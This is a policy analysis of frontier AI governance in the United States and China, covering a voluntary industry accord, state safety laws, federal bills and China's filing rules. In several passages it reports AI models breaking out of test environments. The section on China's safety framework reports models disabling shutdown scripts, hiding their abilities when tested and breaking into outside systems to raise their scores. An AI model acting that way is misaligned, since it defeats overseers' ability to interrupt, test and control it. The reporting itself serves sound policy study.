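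The second layer would help a company whose controls had failed unnoticed. The New York Times report about OpenAI describes a different problem, in which executives overruled employees who had given warnings. To "empower" a team could mean letting it stop a launch or giving it a place in the meeting.

Listed companies have long used similar layers to check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. American law supports that arrangement with common accounting standards and a public body that inspects the auditors, but AI evaluators have neither. Their job is also narrower than the word "audit" suggests, because in the third layer they check only whether the controls work as the company intended. If the company's controls were too weak, an evaluator could truthfully report that every control worked and still not know whether the model was safe.

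Choosing a competent evaluator is difficult too. In one of the incidents that preceded the accord, a Meta model reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Zuckerberg said each company's board would independently review the auditors' reports. That review may be a weaker check at Meta than elsewhere, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

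### What "morally binding" means

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, described it more precisely as a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations", and said its commitments are voluntary. A company that breaks its promise would face public anger and criticism from rivals but no penalty under the accord.

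Rivals have an interest in exposing one another, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules down on all of them. But for the same reason, each may prefer to keep quiet about a competitor's near miss. The accord also gives them no right to inspect each other's models or read each other's audits. They have agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices as models improve.

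Existing law gives the promise slightly more force than Trump's phrase suggests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a company that advertised its four layers but had not built them. That case would punish the false advertising rather than the missing controls, and the FTC would find it harder to act against a company that said nothing about its controls.

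The signatories also wrote that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them, and that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu called this a vague reference that preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime. In practice, Congress could copy a set of steps that six companies have now accepted in writing. It would be awkward for those companies to argue later that outside audits are unworkable, though they could still oppose thresholds, deadlines and fines, which the accord does not mention.

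### What the federal government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main civilian body that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI's blueprint lists developers' partnerships with CAISI among the "building blocks" of a safety framework that the country already has.

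CAISI cannot demand access to a model or block its release. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its staff could download the models because they were open-weight, but CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed American model before release.

The June 2026 order added a second route, run largely by security officials. It called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and identify "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. The order also called for a voluntary framework to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to those models so they could strengthen their defences. The White House added that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

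Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. Nolan reported that the companies agreed to it and that the administration does not plan to publish it. According to her account, which is based partly on people familiar with the talks, a model should be as close to launch-ready as possible when its 30-day review begins. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. The developer's employees would have limited access during the review.

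The last of these terms could matter a lot, because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. But a review of a nearly finished model comes too late to catch problems while the model is being trained. The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

Critics objected to the framework for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill for civilian oversight, objected to burying AI governance inside the national security apparatus. Smaller developers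 worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Vance had warned in Paris about safety rules that protect incumbents, and a private arrangement between officials and the largest companies could protect them too.

There is good reason to keep parts of the framework secret, since a public list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them could help attackers. It is harder to justify keeping the basic definitions secret. According to Nolan's source, neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition.

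### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (Xinhua, 2026) names the force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too.

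The Super Intelligence Force's first task is to keep the United States ahead in AI. It will also deal with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies on the government's behalf. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) says it has no statutory authority. It is also unclear whether the Force is the committee of about ten people that Trump had said would "watch over the whole enterprise".

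Most of the known steps under the accord since September have come through this body. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, described its job as carrying out the accord with the six companies. By 16 October it had held its first meeting and started work under a 120-day deadline, which would fall in mid-February 2027 if the count began that week. It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

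The instruction to report goes beyond the accord, in which the companies promised to report to their own boards and not to the government. No statute backs the Force, so it cannot fine a company that does not report an incident. But its members have influence through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael's department is a customer the companies would not want to lose.

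Daws also reported that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the best-known American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private body writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could supply the common thresholds that the accord lacks. But expulsion hurts stockbrokers because federal law requires most of them to belong. An AI company expelled from a voluntary body could carry on as before, unless Congress made membership compulsory or large customers insisted on it.

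### A start or a settlement

The people who made the accord disagree about how much it settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". He said the technology has "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu took him to mean that the accord had settled the matter.

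Part of the disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. Sacks is right that the companies have accepted a duty to take care, and six rival companies had never before signed this particular set of commitments with a president. But critics complain that the accord has no enforcement, because the companies have not accepted any new obligation to pay, or to stop, if their care proves inadequate.

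The administration's supporters can reply that the companies could begin work the next morning, whereas a federal law might take years and lock in the wrong tests. They can add that hacking and fraud remain crimes, and that the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who commit them with AI. These arguments are a fair defence of the accord as a temporary measure, but they are less persuasive as a case for doing nothing more, because those prosecutions target people who misuse a model and may not reach a developer whose own system escapes control.

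Keeping the audits private is a problem even by the accord's own standard. Its signatories wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, and Johnson said the industry's leaders would provide transparency. A private audit may well give confidence to the board that reads it, but customers and the public have only the company's word that the audit took place and went well, which is roughly what they had before 29 September.

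None of the four layers addresses Amodei's main concern, the pace of frontier AI development. He had called for slowing it, while Trump had promised on the morning of the signing never to stifle the technology's growth. Both could sign because the accord lets a company build a more capable model as fast as it likes, as long as it monitors the model along the way.

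## The case for binding American law

A voluntary accord works only as long as companies want to keep it. State legislators, safety campaigners, former researchers at the leading AI companies and even some of those companies' executives doubt that this is enough. They argue that competition keeps any company from being much more careful than its rivals, that outsiders cannot check companies' claims about their own models, and that a disaster would mostly hurt people who had no say in the risk.

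Congress has not turned this argument into law, but three states have done so in part. Federal policy on frontier AI therefore relies on self-governance, but that description does not fit the United States as a whole.

### Why promises may not hold

Suppose two companies each have a model almost ready and would like two more months to test it. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, it may lose customers and investors to the other. Each therefore has a reason to release early, even if both would prefer that both waited. If a law requires every company to do the tests, a careful company no longer risks losing business to a competitor that skips them.

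Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown so that work on prevention could keep up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the race but asked why the AI industry should police it. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading company could easily protect its lead, so Amodei's diagnosis may be a better argument for public rules than for any plan of his own.

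Employees are best placed to check a company's claims, and in autumn 2026 several spoke out. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

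The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

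These departures are weak evidence about how dangerous the models are. Some worried people stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. The departures are better evidence that the public cannot tell whether OpenAI or its former researchers are right, because the company holds the records.

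The argument about third parties is simpler. Customers can punish a careless company by leaving it, but an epidemic caused by an engineered virus could kill people who had never used a chatbot and so had no business to take elsewhere. Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's law in the state House, told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

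His comparison has a weakness, because governments wrote most car safety rules after many crashes, while advocates of AI laws want rules before the first disaster. They therefore have to rely on tests, forecasts and near misses. In one near miss in July, one of the country's most advanced AI systems broke out of its developer's test environment, according to a statement Lori Trahan's office released with her federal bill that same week.

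### What three states require

California's legislature passed a strict frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group. SB 53 carries out that group's recommendations. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Trump and the six companies signed their accord.

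New York also softened its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts.

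Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

The three laws share one template, so the table lists what each requires of "large" developers. The Illinois details come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

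| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who counts as large | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
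| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except audits and some other duties |

In a safety framework, a company explains how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do when it finds them. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to major property damage. The companies must report on risks from the models they sell and from those they use only internally.

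The biggest change is that a company must now follow its own framework. Before 2026 it could publish a safety policy and ignore it, but California's attorney general can now sue it for doing so. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all earn far more than $500 million a year, so a binding rule had applied to them for almost nine months when their executives joined Trump at the White House.

But the companies still write the frameworks. A company that sets itself a low standard can publish it, meet it and still comply with the law. None of the three laws requires a licence or a state's approval before a release. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

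State lawmakers mostly wanted information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says reporting will let the government monitor dangerous abilities if they emerge, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The state laws therefore partly address the problem of checking private claims. They do much less about the race, because a company that discloses everything on time can still release its model as early as it likes.

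### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The federal government also has one binding law it can use now. Since 1938, the FTC has had the power to stop businesses from using "unfair or deceptive" practices.

In summer 2026 the commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under that power. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing both companies. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

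A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, as when a company advertises safety controls it never built. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Selling an AI agent that destroys customers' files might be unfair.

The companies must take part in the inquiry, whereas they can decline a federal safety review. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. But consumer law is poorly suited to severe risks. It does not require anyone to test a model before release, and a company that uses a model only internally has no customers to deceive about it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company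 breaks it.

A standard as broad as "unfair" also gives whoever runs the commission a lot of discretion. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with the companies he is investigating. A company that has fallen out with the White House could reasonably worry about his two roles, and a company on good terms with it might be treated leniently. A statute with specific duties would reduce both problems.

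### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for such a statute is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July with two more members from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

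Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. This definition would cover a laboratory that spends billions before it earns much revenue, which could fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

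The top tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, a harder question than whether the company had followed its own plan.

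The summary defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. The summary offers no method for doing so, which means two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Fines would be up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order, or $900 million over a 90-day order. Unlike the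 state fines, these would hurt large companies.

Safety advocates liked much, but not all, of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel looks worse after the autumn's resignations and firings than it did in July.

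### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill addresses many of the same issues as the FRONTIER Act but gives the government less power. The comparison below relies on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

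| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Safety standards | The department writes minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for evaluators | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| Blocking a model | The department issues an order, which the company can challenge | The department must persuade a federal court to issue an order |
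| State laws | Overrides state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Both proposals let companies hire their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A licensed evaluator would risk losing its licence, but it would still want to keep its clients. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have expected this conflict, because the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the evaluators' independence.

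The two texts differ most on who must act first in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops and the company goes to court, whereas Anthropic's draft makes the government go to court while the model presumably keeps running. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom the bill made "viscerally angry", objected that the judge would not also be told to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

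Going through a court is a reasonable precaution, because a president could use the power to halt models against companies he disliked. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, thinks it came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. But an independent judge could still review an order within days after it takes effect. If a model is already evading its developer's control, even a short delay before the order could be too long.

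Hashim does say the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft, saying it translated the company's published proposals and left out some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that showing Congress a bill amounts to requesting it, so Anthropic would apparently accept a law this weak. Cimino also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

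Neither proposal had become law by early December. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Amodei published a set of principles for AI legislation the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

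### The federal effort to override the states

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried for over a year to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so overriding one still requires an act of Congress or a court ruling.

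Since then, preemption has become part of a bargain in which Congress would override state laws but impose federal duties in their place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an early version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal would have preempted state laws for three years. The summary of the July bill mentions no time limit.

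Senate leaders were discussing a similar bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks between John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power would be or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

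For supporters of binding law, whether to accept a federal law that preempts state laws depends mostly on whether officials could strengthen the federal rules later. A single national law with licensed evaluators and emergency orders would be stronger than anything the states have now, but a weak one that blocked state laws could be worse than no federal law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

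As of early December, the state laws still stand. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's and Illinois's will take effect on 1 January, two days before the FRONTIER Act expires.

### The case against, and the replies

Opponents of state laws say that a company selling one model nationwide should not have to comply with fifty different sets of state laws. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending nationwide and warned that a costly patchwork of laws would weaken America against China. Frazier and Thierer complained in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few large Democratic states were imposing their will on everyone else.

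The complaint about large states is partly fair. Voters in Texas have no say in California's law, yet the models they use come from companies that must follow it. The number of bills is a weaker argument, since most never pass and many concern other uses of AI. State laws on frontier AI have so far converged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the two earlier laws. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. But more states are considering bills, and the next law may not follow the earlier ones.

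Some opponents also think the state laws may be unconstitutional. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that states may not impose heavy costs beyond their borders for small local benefits. The Constitution does limit states in this way, but courts have applied the limit cautiously. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

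The worry about small firms applies less to these three laws than to AI laws in general. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under them, and the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Investors in AI start-ups can still object that the thresholds may fall later and that large companies will pass on their costs.

The objection that technology will overtake any law is harder to answer. Disclosure rules keep up fairly well, because a company can update its framework as its models change. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason.

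Fixed thresholds are more vulnerable, because more efficient training could let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's lawmakers anticipated this, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds to exempt more developers, but only Congress could lower them.

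## What China's rules require of AI developers

A company in China may not offer a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted its security assessment and given it a filing number. No American law requires anything similar, so China regulates public launches more strictly than the United States does. The difference is much smaller in the months before a launch, when the company is training the model and its own staff may already be using it. A filing number doesn't show that anyone tested the model for severe risks.

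China has no general AI law, so it regulates AI through a collection of documents. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, lists those that apply, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the interim measures in July 2023, and they are still the main rules for chatbots and image generators. Some of the documents below are binding on companies, while others are only advisory.

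| Document | Legal force | State in early December 2026 | What it contains on severe risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | In force since August 2023 | Nothing specific |
| National standard on generative AI security (2025) | Advisory in law, but officials use it to judge filings | In force since November 2025 | No separate test category |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Binding | In force since September 2025 | Nothing |
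| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding, but addressed to the state | In force since January 2026 | A general call for risk monitoring and assessment |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Advisory | Version 3.0 replaced version 2.0 in September 2026 | Loss of control, automated hacking, catastrophic risk |
| Revised measures on internet information services | Would be binding | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | A provision on responding to larger AI safety risks |

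The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest of these, but its AI clause imposes no duties on companies. The passage of Article 20 that Jin (2026) quotes in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law also supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

Other parts of the January amendment do affect companies. The maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and online platforms now face heavier liability if they fail to look for banned content, according to Fang (2026), in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*. As an example of enforcement, Jin described a Beijing company whose app secretly uploaded records of what users had installed and demanded storage access it didn't need when they uploaded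 an AI avatar. Regulators fined the company, but for violating users' privacy.

### Training and internal use

A Chinese company that plans to offer a chatbot needs no licence to start training a large model, and no rule requires it to notify the government once training passes a certain amount of computing power. The interim measures do require it to use lawful sources of training data, respect copyright and get consent for personal information, and officials can later ask where the data came from.

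One binding check applies during research. Under science ethics rules that took effect in December 2023, organisations doing sensitive research must set up an ethics committee. For a short list of projects, outside experts must also re-examine the committee's decision. The list includes models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. A frontier model could well fall into either category. But the company's own committee does the first review, and the rules set no test for whether a model can build weapons or escape control.

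The filing rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Article 2 of the interim measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore use an unreleased model to write its software and run its experiments for a year without a security assessment. The three American state laws are stricter here, since they require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

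The exemption made sense in 2023, when regulators were worried about what chatbots would tell the public and didn't want to burden laboratories that weren't offering their systems to the public. It is poorly suited to a danger that begins inside the laboratory.

### The security assessment

Once the Hangzhou company decides to launch, it must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, almost any chatbot open to the public meets this test. The phrase is older than the chatbot rules. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of AI regulation, finds the same trigger in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media.

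Whether a service needs a filing depends on how it might influence people, not on the model's other abilities. A poetry generator with a million users is more likely to need one than a specialised model that designs proteins for a few laboratories, even though the protein model could be more dangerous.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone. Either way it works from the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which grew out of a technical document of February 2024. That document lists 31 risks in five groups:

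| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine or critical infrastructure |

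The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second test uses questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third test checks for excessive caution. It includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

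The document has no separate group for biological weapons, automated hacking or loss of control. A tester could count instructions for making nerve gas as a danger to national security, which is in the first group, but the document doesn't require any questions about nerve gas.

The pass marks are also unsuited to such risks. The regulator can tolerate a chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to 100 questions out of 1,000 if most of those answers are rude or biased. The same failure rate on questions about pathogens would be alarming, because a single useful answer may be enough to help someone cause serious harm.

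The 2024 document did mention these dangers in its general provisions, which told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in malware and in biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test questions or pass mark for these risks, so they entered the filing system almost three years ago only as advice.

### Who can say no

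The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there test the model themselves and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing. If officials are not satisfied, the company revises the model and submits it again. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year.

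This filing works as an approval, although Chinese law doesn't call it a licence and filings are normally a formality. The company can't lawfully launch without the number. The interim measures don't list grounds for refusal or set a deadline for a decision, so officials have wide discretion, and a developer that wants to launch soon has good reason to accept whatever officials suggest.

Apps that only call a model someone else has already filed need a lighter registration with the provincial office. Models that run on a phone must also be filed. Seven such services completed their filings in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly review, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

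If a company finds after launch that its model is producing illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model, and report the matter. The labelling measures also require a notice that users can see or hear saying that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file identifying the provider. These measures took effect just after the State Council released its AI Plus plan, and IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* covers both. Labels help investigators trace a forged video, but they don't stop a model from helping someone make a toxin.

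Officials can also act against a service after its release. Under the interim measures, they can warn a provider, order it to fix the problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, Merits & Tree reported. No American regulator has done anything comparable. But these totals mostly show how well the CAC can police a large number of products and posts. Finding a frontier model with a dangerous ability among them would take a different kind of search.

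Another set of binding rules, on AI services that imitate human personality and interaction, took effect in July. China is quickly adding rules for particular uses of AI but has kept the general exemption for internal models.

### Open weights

The Hangzhou company might publish its model's weights so that anyone can download the model. The interim measures apply to services for the public in China and do not mention weights. If the company also runs its own chatbot, it files for the chatbot. If a second company downloads the model and builds a public service in Shanghai, the second company files for that service. A user who runs the model privately, or a business that deploys it in Brazil, files nothing with Beijing.

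It seems unclear whether the rules cover a company that only uploads a model's weights. Its lawyers could argue either way about whether a download page is a "service", so a cautious company would ask the regulator first. This matters because most leading Chinese developers publish weights, and the CAC cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists two weaknesses of open models: users can remove or weaken their safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit how their safeguards work. The filing rules have no separate step for the decision to release a model's weights.

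### The safety framework

The framework contains China's most developed official thinking on severe risk. Version 2.0, from September 2025, introduced the principle of preventing loss of control. TC260 published version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan.

The new version is less speculative than its predecessors. TC260 describes things models have reportedly done already, rather than imagining an AI that might one day seek power. According to one box, some models refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Others noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt a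 model and the value of safety tests.

The committee warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether its speed and direction could go beyond what people can foresee and control. It wants "consensus norms" for catastrophic risks but proposes only to study them. The principle on loss of control now covers AI agents and repeats Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

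TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority," and it describes preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance. It also counts foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's security risks, in the same chapter as models that resist shutdown.

Companies can ignore these recommendations without penalty. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the framework "is not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Chinese companies still have a reason to respect it, because the agency that guided its drafting also decides on filings. It is hard to know how strong that reason is, since nobody outside the process can see which recommendations officials raise with applicants.

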